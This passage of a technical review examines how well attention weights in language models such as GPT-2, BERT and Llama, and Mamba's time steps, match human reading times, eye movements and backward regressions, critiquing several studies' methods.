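The result is 1 if all earlier tokens have equal weight and 0 if one token has all the weight. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.68. They also measured how far attention shifts from one token to the next by adding up the absolute changes in the weights. The best versions of their measures adjusted each weight for the size of the vector it multiplies, because a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little.

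They took these scores from the last layer of the small version of GPT-2, a decoder. One set of human data came from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see each new word and can't go back. The other came from tracking the eyes of ten people as they read newspaper editorials. The baseline included word length, frequency and GPT-2's surprisal. The table shows how much the predicted reading time rises when a score rises by one standard deviation.

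| Predictor | Self-paced reading | Eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of attention | 6.87 ms | not significant |
| Surprisal, in the same regression | 2.56 ms | 4.22 ms |
| Shift of attention | 6.59 ms | 1.05 ms |
| Surprisal, in the same regression | 2.82 ms | 3.81 ms |

Attention clearly adds something in self-paced reading, where its effect is more than twice that of surprisal. In eye tracking, which is closer to ordinary reading, it adds little or nothing.

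In *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025) used the same self-paced data with a fuller baseline that included the frequency of two-word and three-word sequences. The spread of attention in an ordinary transformer still had an effect, but only 1.77 ms per standard deviation, about 0.5% of the 335 ms average reading time. In a transformer that also processes grammatical structure, the effect was 2.91 ms. Each model explained some variation in reading time that the other did not.

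Both studies add up the entropies of a word's tokens, so a word that the tokenizer splits into three can score about three times as high as one it leaves whole. The tokenizer splits long and rare words most often, so the attention score could partly reflect word length and frequency if the baseline doesn't fully capture their influence.

Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, avoid this problem by averaging over a word's tokens, and their results are much less consistent. In one eye-tracking dataset, the spread of GPT-2's attention improved the regression more than surprisal did, but reading times were shorter where attention was more spread out, the opposite of what was expected. The effect was also reversed in the self-paced data that the other two studies used, and it had the expected sign only in a third dataset, also self-paced.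 Averaging may not be the only cause of the difference, because their main analysis also used raw attention without the adjustment for vector size.

Dotlačil and Takmaz also tested matched sentences, which reduce the need for statistical controls. People read "called" more slowly in "the firemen that the residents called" than in "the firemen that called the residents". The verb is the same in both, so its length and frequency can't explain the delay. Surprisal didn't differ between the two versions either. In 24 such pairs, attention was spread more widely in the harder version, as cue-based retrieval predicts. But they measured the spread at the word before the verb, which is "residents" in one version and "that" in the other, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

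These results support a link between attention and some difficulties in reading. They are not evidence that an attention map shows where people look, because the regressions did not test the weight each word receives, which is what a map displays.

### A model without attention

If a match with reading times depended on attention, models without attention should not show one. Mamba is a language model of this kind. It reads one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates with every token. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, examined a quantity in this update called the time step, Δ. In simplified form, the rule is:

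new memory = a^Δ × old memory + Δ × b × input

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns, and b is a weight that depends on the input. If a is 0.5, a time step of 0.1 keeps 93% of the old memory and a time step of 3 keeps 12.5%. A larger time step makes the model keep less of the old memory and take in more of the current token. Mamba calculates a new time step, Δ, for every token, and Yamamoto and colleagues interpret it as the time the model spends on that token.

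They compared each layer's time steps with the self-paced reading data that Oh and Schuler used. The best layer of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters explained 22% of the variation in reading times by itself, about the same as GPT-2's surprisal (21%). The best layer of a model with 130 million parameters explained 18%.

Controlling for other predictors also removed most of this agreement. Length, frequency, word position and GPT-2's surprisal together explained about 53% of the variation, and adding the smaller model's best layer raised this to 54%. The gain was statistically significant, as it was for 8 of the model's 24 layers. That layer's time steps tended to shrink as a story went on, so if people also read faster towards the end, position in the story would also contribute to the agreement. In eye-tracking data, no layer of either model explained more than 4% of the variation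 by itself.

Mamba's predictions of the next word also match human data well. In *Revenge of the Fallen*, Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024) compared surprisal from transformers with surprisal from Mamba and RWKV, another model with a recurrent memory, using models of similar sizes trained on the same text. The transformers fit two eye-tracking datasets as well or better at every size, but Mamba and RWKV fit one self-paced reading dataset better at nearly every size. For each of the six datasets of the N400, a brain response to unexpected words, the best fit came from a model without standard attention.

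Changing how attention works within a transformer also seems to matter little. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) tested small transformers with different limits on attention and found minimal gains in how well they fitted reading times. The ranking of the limits changed with the number of layers and the training text.

A match with reading times is therefore weak evidence that a transformer's attention works like a reader's. Models with quite different designs can learn which words are rare, unexpected or at the start of a sentence, and their internal quantities will then tend to vary with reading times. Attention and Mamba's time step may also be similar in a more specific way, since both control how much a word changes the model's internal state. Yamamoto and colleagues say they can't yet explain why the time step predicts reading times. A more direct test would compare attention weights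 and time steps on the same eye-tracking data, with the same controls for length, frequency and surprisal.

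## Does the agreement reflect the reader's task or ordinary reading?

People looking for someone's employer read a biography differently from people reading it out of general interest, and a model trained to find employers might shift its attention in a similar way. If so, the match between attention and gaze would reflect more than a shared sensitivity to long and rare words, because a word's length and frequency don't depend on what the reader wants to find out. In single sentences, the match mostly reflects ordinary reading. In longer passages with a question to answer, training on the task brings attention somewhat closer to gaze, but the effect is slight for native speakers and disappears when readers don't know the question.

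### The same sentences read in two ways

Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018), in *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*, recorded the eye movements of 12 native English speakers in three conditions. In the first two, participants read 400 sentences from film reviews and 300 from Wikipedia biographies at their own pace, with occasional questions. In the third, they read 407 similar Wikipedia sentences and reported whether each one contained a particular relation, such as a person's employer, nationality or award. They checked for only one relation in each block of sentences, so they always knew what to look for.

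All 12 people read faster when looking for a relation. Their average time fell from 7.2 to 4.2 seconds per sentence, and they skipped more words.

The two Wikipedia conditions share 48 sentences. Brandl and colleagues used these recordings to test BERT, RoBERTa and T5. For the shared sentences, they compared each model's word scores with the recordings from each condition. The table gives the correlations.

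| Source of the word scores | Natural reading | Task reading |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BERT trained on the relation task, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Word frequency | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| T5, last-layer average | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| BERT trained on the relation task, last-layer average | 0.15 | 0.23 |
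| BERT, last-layer average | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa, last-layer average | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Attention flow, which traces attention back through all the layers, was closer to natural reading than to task reading for every model. BERT's flow was almost as close to natural reading as the same people's task reading was (0.72). Word frequency, which can't depend on what a reader is looking for, was also closer to natural reading than to task reading. Brandl and colleagues conclude that flow captures the patterns of natural reading but not the changes that come with a task.

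A partial correlation gives a rough idea of what flow shares with only one kind of reading. With task reading held constant, the correlation between BERT's flow and natural reading is:

(0.69 − 0.62 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.62²)(1 − 0.72²)) = 0.45

With natural reading held constant instead, the correlation between flow and task reading is only 0.25.

Noise could explain some of this difference. When readers were searching, they spent less time on each sentence and skipped more words, so the average reading times are probably less reliable. This would lower every correlation in the right-hand column.

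The order of the sessions is another problem. Everyone read the Wikipedia sentences naturally in the first session and searched for relations in the second, so they had already seen the 48 shared sentences. Hollenstein, Tröndle and colleagues (2023), in *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification*, advise against using these recordings to compare the two kinds of reading, mainly because the brain activity they also measured can differ between sessions. They recommend a newer dataset, in which participants alternated between the two within one session. In that dataset, 16 people averaged 5.8 seconds per sentence in natural reading and 4.8 when searching, though five of them were slower when searching. Practice or familiarity may therefore account for part of the larger difference in the older recordings.

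The last-layer averages show a weak opposite trend, with slightly higher agreement for task reading in three of the four rows. Brandl and colleagues suggest that heads in later layers may be more specialised for solving tasks. But the differences are no larger than 0.08 and come from only 48 sentences. Across all 407 task sentences, training BERT to find relations did not improve its last-layer agreement with gaze, which was 0.09 before and 0.08 after.

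Training made no difference to flow either, but flow is not well suited to detecting such a change. On the task sentences, BERT's flow scores stayed between 0.57 and 0.61, whether flow was traced back from the first, sixth or last layer. In BERT-large, the results from the middle and last layers were identical to two decimal places. Brandl and colleagues attribute this similarity to the fact that the narrowest link along a path limits how much can pass. They also cite earlier research in which training on a task mostly changed the later layers. If flow depends little on those layers, it could stay the same even if training changed their attention.

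### A model of ordinary reading

Brandl and colleagues also compared the transformers with the E-Z Reader, a rule-based model of eye movements in ordinary reading. The E-Z Reader assumes that people attend to one word at a time and recognise it in two stages. As *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading* explains, the first stage is a familiarity check, which is quicker for words that are common or predictable from the context, and slower for words that are long or further from the centre of vision, where sight is less sharp. The end of this check triggers preparation for the next eye movement. In the second stage, the reader finishes identifying the word, and attention moves to the next one.

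Reichle and Reingold (2013) show in *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link* why attention has to move ahead of the eyes. They estimate from brain recordings that seeing a word and starting to recognise it takes about 148 milliseconds. In a 240-millisecond fixation, this leaves only 92 milliseconds to prepare the next eye movement, which takes 125 to 200. A reader must therefore start processing a word while still looking at the one before it.

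The model is weaker on sentence meaning. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* calls its difficulty with higher-level language processing a widely acknowledged shortcoming. But its developers later added a stage for integrating words after recognising them. According to *Eyettention II*, difficulties in understanding can now delay or change a planned eye movement, which is how the model accounts for regressions.

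Brandl and colleagues ran the E-Z Reader 1,000 times with its default settings. They used a simple language model to estimate each word's predictability from only the four preceding words. None of this depends on a film's quality or a person's employer, so the E-Z Reader's score shows how well ordinary reading habits can predict gaze.

The researchers also trained two small networks, a CNN and a network with a single attention layer, on the tasks alone. Only the word vectors were pretrained. To score the words, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among its inputs by working backward one layer at a time. The correlations below are averages over sentences.

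| Source of the word scores | Film reviews | Wikipedia, task reading |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Word frequency | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Small attention network, attention weights | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Small attention network, LRP | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CNN, LRP | 0.26 | 0.18 |

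Brandl and colleagues conclude that small networks trained from scratch match gaze much less closely than transformers do. This is true of the LRP scores, but on the Wikipedia sentences the small attention network's own weights matched gaze as well as BERT's flow did.

The E-Z Reader was best on the film reviews and BERT on Wikipedia. The type of text is a better explanation for this difference than the reader's task, because on the 48 shared sentences, BERT's lead over the E-Z Reader was slightly larger in natural reading (0.69 against 0.57) than in task reading (0.62 against 0.53).

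Reading the film reviews involved almost no task. Brandl and colleagues count them as task-specific reading, but the dataset labels them as normal reading. Participants were told only to read the sentences, and they rated the film after just 47 of the 400. Some may have judged every film in case a question followed, but the instructions didn't require it.

Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, give an example from these recordings in which readers seem to focus on sentiment. Word length could also explain their reading times, even if they had no interest in whether the review was positive. In "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", a third of the total reading time went to "mesmerizing", which is both the word that most clearly makes the review positive and the longest word. "Achieves" is the second longest and had the second-largest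 share (0.23), and the shares of all seven words follow their length, apart from ties.

### Word classes and predictability

A correlation over a whole sentence can hide large differences between types of words. On the film reviews, attention flow correlated with reading times at only 0.12 for proper nouns, 0.16 for other nouns and 0.16 for verbs. Correlations within a word class tend to be lower because the words are more alike, but the E-Z Reader's correlations were very consistent across the six most common classes.

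Much of flow's overall agreement on these sentences probably comes from differences between word classes, such as lower scores for "the" and "of" than for nouns. A heat map based on flow could then identify the short function words that readers often skip, but give little information about which noun they looked at longest.

Word frequency overestimated how long people spent reading names, because names are rare in ordinary text. It did well on prepositions, which are common and quick to read.

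Brandl and colleagues then divided the words into equal-sized groups by predictability. The transformers matched gaze better on predictable words than on unpredictable ones. The E-Z Reader's match with gaze depended less on predictability, and its correlation was still 0.3 to 0.4 on the least predictable words. On the film reviews, the transformers did better than the E-Z Reader only on words with a probability above 0.03.

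Words within a group are about equally predictable, so E-Z Reader's advantage on hard words presumably comes from length and frequency. Brandl and colleagues say that transformers fail to capture how reading time depends on word length. Their method may have contributed to this, because it gives a split word the largest score among its pieces and adds nothing for length.

### The words a classifier needs

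The researchers also tested whether the words people look at longest are the ones a classifier needs. They trained BERT on each task, then gave it the words of a sentence one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring word. If the scores identify the words the classifier needs, the probability of the correct label should rise quickly.

The two small networks produced the best orderings on both tasks, although their LRP scores matched gaze less closely than any transformer's attention flow did. Adding words by frequency was worse than adding them at random, presumably because common words such as "the" came first. The transformers' attention flows all gave similar results.

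Human gaze did about as well as the E-Z Reader on the film reviews. On the relation sentences, gaze did better than every transformer's attention flow, and only the small networks beat it. This is the study's best evidence that a real task led people to look at useful words and that attention flow missed some of the effect. It also fits with people having read the film reviews mostly as they would ordinary text.

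The small networks may have done well because of the words they ranked first. For sentiment, the CNN ranked adjectives first more often than the other methods, which tended to rank nouns first. For relations, every method mostly ranked proper nouns first, though the E-Z Reader did so least often and gave too much importance to punctuation.

Brandl and colleagues link these results to how widely each method spreads its scores. The table shows this spread as entropy in bits, out of a maximum of 4.09.

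| Source of the word scores | Film reviews | Wikipedia, task reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 3.44 | 3.38 |
| E-Z Reader | 3.44 | 3.46 |
| BERT, attention flow | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| CNN, LRP | 2.93 | 2.98 |
| Small attention network, LRP | 2.16 | 1.81 |

In their view, people and pretrained transformers spread their attention over many words because this suits reading in general, while the small networks concentrate on the few words that matter for the task. They suggest this concentration explains the small networks' success. But the test uses only how the words rank by score, so concentrating the scores without changing the ranking would not improve the result. More likely, the small networks had learned only the task, which made their scores both more concentrated and better ranked.

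The test is also not a strict measure of faithfulness, because it measured which words BERT's predictions depended on, while the scores explain the small networks' outputs.

### Answering questions about a passage

Zou and colleagues used longer texts and harder questions, and found that the task had more influence. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about passages from English exams. Matching words in the passage with words in the four options gave the right answer only 26 to 27% of the time, so the questions required some understanding. Participants answered 78% of the questions correctly. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa averaged 37% before training on similar questions and 73% afterwards.

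Participants also had a reason to read selectively. They earned a bonus for each correct answer, and it shrank as they spent longer on the passage.

The first of the four experiments grouped questions by type, so readers could develop a strategy for each type. The last column shows whether training the models on questions made their attention weights better at predicting reading times.

| Readers | When they saw the question | Passages | Words per minute | Did training help? |
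|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native, questions grouped by type | Before reading | 800 | 457 | Yes for details, no for general questions |
| Non-native, question types mixed | Before reading | 96 | 298 | Yes |
| Native, question types mixed | Before reading | 96 | 506 | Slightly |
| Non-native, question types mixed | After reading | 96 | 225 | No |

The most informative experiment had people read without knowing the question. Training improved the predictions only when readers knew the question. The regressions' flexibility can't explain this difference, because they used the same number of attention weights before and after training.

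In the first experiment, the attention weights still predicted reading time after Zou and colleagues removed the effects of word length, frequency, surprisal and position on the screen. The weights had a correlation of about 0.3 with the remaining differences in reading time. This fell to about 0.2, or 4% of the remaining variation, when the researchers also removed the effect of each word's relevance to the question. One reviewer warned in the paper's published reviews that weak estimates of frequency and surprisal could inflate these figures. The researchers got similar results with new estimates based on more text and on GPT-2.

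People's first look at a word depended mainly on text features. The word's relevance to the question mostly affected how often they returned to it. Zou and colleagues compare these two stages of reading to a transformer's layers, where shallow layers respond to text features and deep layers respond to relevance. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because a transformer doesn't reread words. In models with random parameters, every layer responded to text features. Pretraining strengthened this response in the shallow layers and weakened it in the deep ones, where training on questions weakened it further.

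Zou and colleagues conclude that human attention in this task can be explained as optimising performance. A reviewer objected that the study does not derive a single optimal pattern of attention. It extracts 144 patterns and uses regression to find the mixture that best fits human gaze. In response, the researchers added the result for the simple average of all the heads, which does not require choosing a mixture.

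The same reviewer asked whether training a model on one type of question would make its attention better match that of people reading for that type. The researchers tried this, and the match did not improve. They note that they had only 520 questions about details and 280 about general meaning, compared with nearly 88,000 in the original training. Still, people adapted their reading to the type of question, and the models did not adapt in a way that matched people's reading.

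The models also had information the readers lacked. Zou and colleagues took the attention weights from the run in which the model received the correct answer along with the question and passage. Readers saw the answer options only after finishing the passage. Some of the attention to relevant words may therefore reflect their similarity to the answer.

### Why the two studies differ

The tasks probably account for part of the difference. In the ZuCo recordings, readers only had to notice whether a sentence contained a detail such as someone's nationality. They could often tell from a few words, and sentences averaged only 20 words, so there was little irrelevant text to hurry through. The exam passages were much longer, with few lines relevant to the question, and people spent longer on the most relevant line.

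The readers also differed, as all the ZuCo participants were native English speakers. In the exam passages, relevance had a weaker effect on native speakers than on non-native ones, and training improved the predictions for native speakers only slightly. Zou and colleagues suggest that skilled readers may not need to look longer at important words to process them.

The method matters at least as much. A regression can give a large coefficient to a deep head that responds to relevance, whereas flow combines all heads and layers into one score that barely changes with training. Even the last-layer average can hide one useful head among 11 others. The regression is therefore better at detecting task information anywhere in the attention weights.

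The two studies also treat split words differently, since Zou and colleagues add up the weights of a word's pieces. But this can't explain the gain from training, because training doesn't change the number of pieces in a word.

Researchers could compare natural and task reading directly by fitting the 144 attention heads separately to each in the newer ZuCo recordings, where both took place in the same session. If training improved the fit only for task reading, the result would also hold for short sentences and native speakers.

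### Gaze compared with rationales

The researchers also used the exam passages to test whether gaze agrees with the words people mark as important. At least 26 people marked the key words in each passage. Other people then tried to answer the question from those words alone, and the researchers discarded the marks if the answer was wrong. In the experiments where readers knew the question, the remaining marks helped predict reading times even after controls for text features, but they made no significant contribution when readers didn't know it.

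This control is important because the relevant words tended to be longer content words, which people look at for longer anyway. Without it, gaze could appear to follow the rationale even when the reader did not know the question.

Brandl and colleagues tested whether gaze could replace rationales for evaluating explanations, using webcam recordings of 126 people reading in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. The texts averaged 80 to 97 tokens, and participants could see the question while they read. Their gaze overlapped only moderately with the marked answers, with an average ROC AUC of about 0.6 to 0.7.

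Better recordings may raise this figure considerably. For a subset of the English texts, the researchers recruited 19 unpaid volunteers. Webcams tracked the volunteers' gaze more accurately than that of the paid online workers (43% against 24% on the software's calibration measure), and their gaze identified the answer with a median ROC AUC of 0.77 to 0.81. The volunteers may also have read more carefully, so better tracking may not explain all of the improvement.

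Even so, the overlap is limited because people have to read other words to find the answer, and those words accumulate reading time too. In English, the match was worse when the answer came later in the text. Brandl and colleagues suggest that people stop reading once they find the answer, so fewer other words have long reading times when it comes early. The match was also about 0.10 better for answers of one or two words than for longer ones.

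Readers may also spend longer on the parts of a text they find difficult, which aren't necessarily the parts that support the answer and that a rationale would mark. The longer people spent on a text, the more likely they were to answer incorrectly, with correlations between reading time and accuracy from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German.

Gaze could still be useful if it gave the same ranking of explanation methods as rationales. Brandl and colleagues tested this with four multilingual encoder models in three languages. For each of the 12 model-language pairs, they ranked five methods: first-layer attention, last-layer attention, attention rollout, LRP and gradient × input, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. The gaze and rationale rankings correlated significantly in nine of the 12 cases, with values from 0.52 to 0.97.

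These tests probably overstate the significance of the correlations. A correlation of 0.52 is far from significant with five methods but just significant with 15 pairs. The researchers trained each model three times, so they may have counted each method three times, even though repeated runs of the same method on the same texts are not independent.

The methods also rank differently against gaze than against rationales. LRP identified the answer words with a ROC AUC of 0.67 to 0.96, while the attention scores were mostly below 0.65. The gradient-based methods generally ranked highest against rationales, except in the largest model, where first-layer attention tended to rank first by both standards. First-layer attention tended to rank higher against gaze than against rationales, which Brandl and colleagues connect to its well-known agreement with reading times. A researcher who replaced rationales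 with gaze would therefore tend to overrate first-layer attention as a way of finding the answer.

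## Do large decoder models also attend where people look?

Most of the evidence on attention and reading comes from encoders such as BERT, but today's large language models are mostly decoders. In two direct comparisons, decoder attention matched reading times less closely than encoder attention did. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because decoders give extra attention to the first words of a text regardless of their meaning. Other researchers have used decoder attention to predict which earlier words readers look back at. Larger models predict this better, while training a model to follow instructions makes little difference.

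### Why early words receive more attention

Suppose a decoder reads four tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights from token 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights from token 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Weights from token 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
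| Average received | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The first token receives about eight times as much attention as the last, although the model does not favor either one. More tokens can attend to early tokens, and the tokens near the start give them larger weights because they divide their attention among fewer tokens.

Dividing each column's total by the number of tokens that can attend to that column's token is only a partial correction, and gives averages of 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. If a researcher first multiplies each weight by the number of tokens available in its row, all four averages become 1. A researcher can also use only the last token's row, because the last token can attend to every other token.

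Using a single target is not enough for rollout or flow, which trace attention through several layers. With two layers of the even attention above, and ignoring residual connections, rollout from the last token again gives 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. Abnar and Zuidema therefore advise adjusting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying either method to a decoder.

Metzger, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, propose a correction for attention flow. They divide the flow from token m to token n by 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is presumably the number of tokens. The two m's cancel, leaving 1 + O − n, which depends on the target token but not on the input word. As printed, the formula can therefore adjust for differences between targets, but it can't change how the input words rank for a single target.

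### Attention sinks

Decoders also often give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A single sink can greatly lower a rank correlation. Suppose attention and gaze rank the ten words of a sentence identically, with the opening "The" in last place. If "The" becomes a sink and moves to first place in the attention ranking, every other word drops one place and the Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0.45.

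*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (May 2026) found a large sink in one DeepSeek model, where later words gave the first word an average of 79% of their attention. In a related model, apparently the version trained on images as well as text, the figure was 15%. If each later word spread its attention evenly over itself and the words before it, the first word of a ten-word sentence would get about 20%.

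Some tokenizers add a start marker, which may act as the sink. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) drops this marker but does not rescale the remaining weights when comparing attention with eye movements. If a word gives 0.90 of its attention to the marker and 0.05 to each of two other words, rescaling would turn both small weights into 0.50. Dropping the marker doesn't remove the sink if the sink is a real word.

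### People judging assistant responses

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, 24 people read two responses to each prompt and chose the better one. All of them had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught in English. The paper calls the responses model-generated, but it also describes their source, the OpenAssistant Conversations collection, as human-generated.

For each word, the researchers measured total reading time, the number of fixations and the length of the first fixation. They assigned three people to each prompt, but participants could skip a third of their prompts. Only 214 of the 652 responses had data from all three people, so the averages are noisy.

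They compared these measures with attention in five encoders (versions of BERT and RoBERTa) and twelve decoders with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, including Phi 1.5, Mistral 7B and models from the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 series. Four of the decoders were tuned to follow instructions or match human preferences, and three were reward models, which score responses for use in training other models. For each layer, the researchers averaged attention across heads, added up the attention each word received and calculated a Spearman correlation within each response.

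Encoders matched the readers best in their first layer, while most decoders did so in their middle and upper layers. The decoders' early layers had low correlations, except in Phi 1.5, the smallest of them. Even at each model's best layer, encoders consistently matched the readers more closely than decoders did. In every type of model, attention correlated least with the length of the first fixation.

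The researchers suggest that encoders do better because they use context from both directions. Word position could also be responsible. The researchers removed special tokens but describe no correction for the causal mask, which gives earlier words more chances to receive attention. Responses averaged 58 words, so the opening words had a large advantage. The more evenly a layer spreads its attention, the more its uncorrected scores rank words from first to last. This could explain the poor results from the decoders' early layers without any difference in how they process words.

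Preference tuning had little effect on the correlations. Llama 2 and its chat version had similar correlations across layers, and the base version of Llama 3.1 generally matched readers slightly better than its instruction-tuned version and a reward model built on it. Llama 3 and 3.1 had lower correlations than Llama 2 despite their larger training sets.

The reward models matched readers better when they received the prompt together with the response. One possible explanation is that, as the researchers point out, participants also read the prompt first. Another is that the response no longer comes first in the input, so an attention sink at the first token would fall outside the response. Putting an unrelated prompt of the same length before each response could separate these explanations.

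Correlations also differed between preferred and rejected responses, especially in decoders. This difference is weak evidence about the participants' own preferences, because the researchers used the collection's original labels, which participants agreed with only 58% of the time. Preferred responses were also longer, which changes the effect of position.

### BERT and Llama on the same sentences

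Mouratidi and Poesio compared BERT with Llama 3.1 8B, using the ZuCo recordings of natural and task reading. They prefixed each sentence with instructions like those the participants had received. The table gives correlations averaged over six eye-movement scores, one of which combined the other five. For raw attention, it uses each model's best layer.

| Source of the word scores | BERT, natural reading | BERT, task reading | Llama, natural reading | Llama, task reading |
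|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.40 | similar |
| Attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

BERT had the higher correlation in every comparison. Of the three methods, flow matched gaze best for BERT and worst for Llama.

Mouratidi and Poesio applied a position correction only to flow, citing Metzger and colleagues. They traced flow only to the last token, so the formula as printed would have had no effect. They describe their correction as a decay and may have used another form. They suggest that the correction may have weakened the signal.

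The other two scores are also skewed by word position. The raw attention score averages what each word received from all the others, which favours early words in a decoder. The saliency score averages a word's effect on the model's output at every position, which also favours early words because they can affect more of a decoder's outputs than late ones can. The gap between BERT and Llama is therefore probably overstated, though we can't tell by how much.

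Llama also has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT, and it was trained to predict the next word, whereas BERT was trained to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides. Mouratidi and Poesio found that Llama's attention was related more to surprisal than to word length or frequency, while the reverse was true for BERT. They recommend comparing models of similar size.

Llama's attention still helped predict eye movements. On sentences the regression had not seen, adding raw attention to word length, frequency, word type and surprisal gave an R² of 0.3 to 0.4, significantly better than those properties alone. The best BERT regression, which used attention flow, reached about 0.5.

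Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that attention matched gaze poorly in the first layer, but they disagree about where the match is best. *OASST-ETC Dataset* found the best match in the middle and upper layers. Mouratidi and Poesio found it in the second of the model's 32 layers, followed by a decline and a slight rise near the end. Their texts were single sentences preceded by instructions, while the participants in *OASST-ETC Dataset* read whole responses. Until someone tests both kinds of text with the same position correction, we can't safely assume that either layer pattern holds for decoders in general.

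Results may also depend on which eye-movement measure is used. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) predicted reading times in five languages from language models' internal vectors rather than their attention weights. Vectors from early layers predicted first fixations and gaze duration better than surprisal did, but surprisal predicted total reading time better. The results also varied strongly between languages.

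### Predicting where readers look back

A decoder's attention always points backwards, so it is natural to compare it with readers' regressions, or backward eye movements. Nastase (2025), in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, notes that researchers still don't fully understand the role of regressions in comprehension.

Gao and colleagues tested this in 2023 with recordings of 52 native and 56 non-native English speakers. The participants read 148 sentences from science articles, one at a time, in a brain scanner. For each pair of words, the researchers counted how often a reader's eyes jumped from the later word to the earlier one. They used a regression to predict these counts from the attention weights between the same two words, with a separate coefficient for each head in a layer.

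This avoids adding up the attention each word receives, the main source of the position problem. Position can still affect the result because a word near the start has fewer earlier words to divide its attention among.

The score is the model's R² divided by a human ceiling, which is the R² from using the group average to predict one reader's regressions. The table gives each model's best layer.

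| Model | Parameters | Heads per layer | Native readers | Non-native readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 20 | 35% | 40% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 32 | 53% | 62% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 40 | 56% | 64% |
| LLaMA | 30 billion | 52 | 63% | 69% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 64 | 64% | 70% |

These percentages look high because the ceiling is low. For native readers, the ceiling is an R² of only 0.156, so the largest model explains about 10% of the variation in one person's regressions.

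Simple attention patterns can account for much of that. Gao and colleagues also predicted the regressions from three fixed patterns, which were attention to the first, previous and current word. For native readers, these patterns had an R² of 0.047, or 30% of the ceiling. If the two analyses are comparable, GPT-2's attention predicted the regressions only slightly better than these patterns, which require no knowledge of language, while LLaMA's attention predicted them considerably better.

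Larger models also have more heads, so the regression has more predictors. In an ordinary regression, even useless predictors raise R² on the data used to fit it, by about the number of predictors divided by the number of observations. With roughly 7,400 word pairs, 20 useless heads would reach about 2% of the native ceiling and 64 would reach about 6%. This explains some, but not most, of the increase with size.

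The increase also slows among the largest models, to only one percentage point between 30 and 65 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues predict that a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 89% for native readers if the trend continued, but a straight line through their scores, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives only about 70%.

The pattern across layers also varied with model size. GPT-2's match with readers fell quickly in its deeper layers, while LLaMA's stayed high throughout. LLaMA's pattern is more like the strong middle and upper layers in *OASST-ETC Dataset* than the early peak that Mouratidi and Poesio found.

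### Size and instruction tuning

*Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with the native readers, using a stricter method. It fitted a ridge regression, which limits the size of the coefficients, and tested it on sentences not used in the fitting. The match still improved as model size increased from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did not differ significantly.

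Testing on new sentences makes it unlikely that the size effect is just overfitting. Nastase adds that earlier studies of brain activity found the same effect after researchers reduced large models to the same number of predictors as small ones. But the test set had only 15 of the 148 sentences, so the result may depend on which sentences were chosen. Larger models also have more heads, which give the regression more patterns to combine, so a better prediction does not mean that a typical head in a large model attends more like a reader.

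Before this analysis, Gao and colleagues subtracted attention to the first, previous and current word from the weights. This removes attention sinks, but it may also remove some real agreement with human eye movements. They say they did this because similar patterns do not appear in human eye movements, yet the 2023 study found that these patterns explained part of people's regressions.

The effect of size on predicting regressions may not extend to reading times. Bensemann and colleagues found that an encoder's size was unrelated to how well it matched reading times, and *OASST-ETC Dataset* also reports little effect of size on this match. Reading times depend heavily on properties of single words, which small models can capture. In a regression, the eyes move from one word back to an earlier one, so predicting it may depend more on how well a model relates the two words.

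Both studies of regressions also tested Alpaca and Vicuna, versions of LLaMA tuned on instructions and ChatGPT conversations, respectively. In the 2023 study, tuning lowered the scores for native readers by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, which the researchers call a small but significant loss. In the 2025 study, they found no difference between base and tuned models. Any effect of tuning is therefore much smaller than the effect of size.

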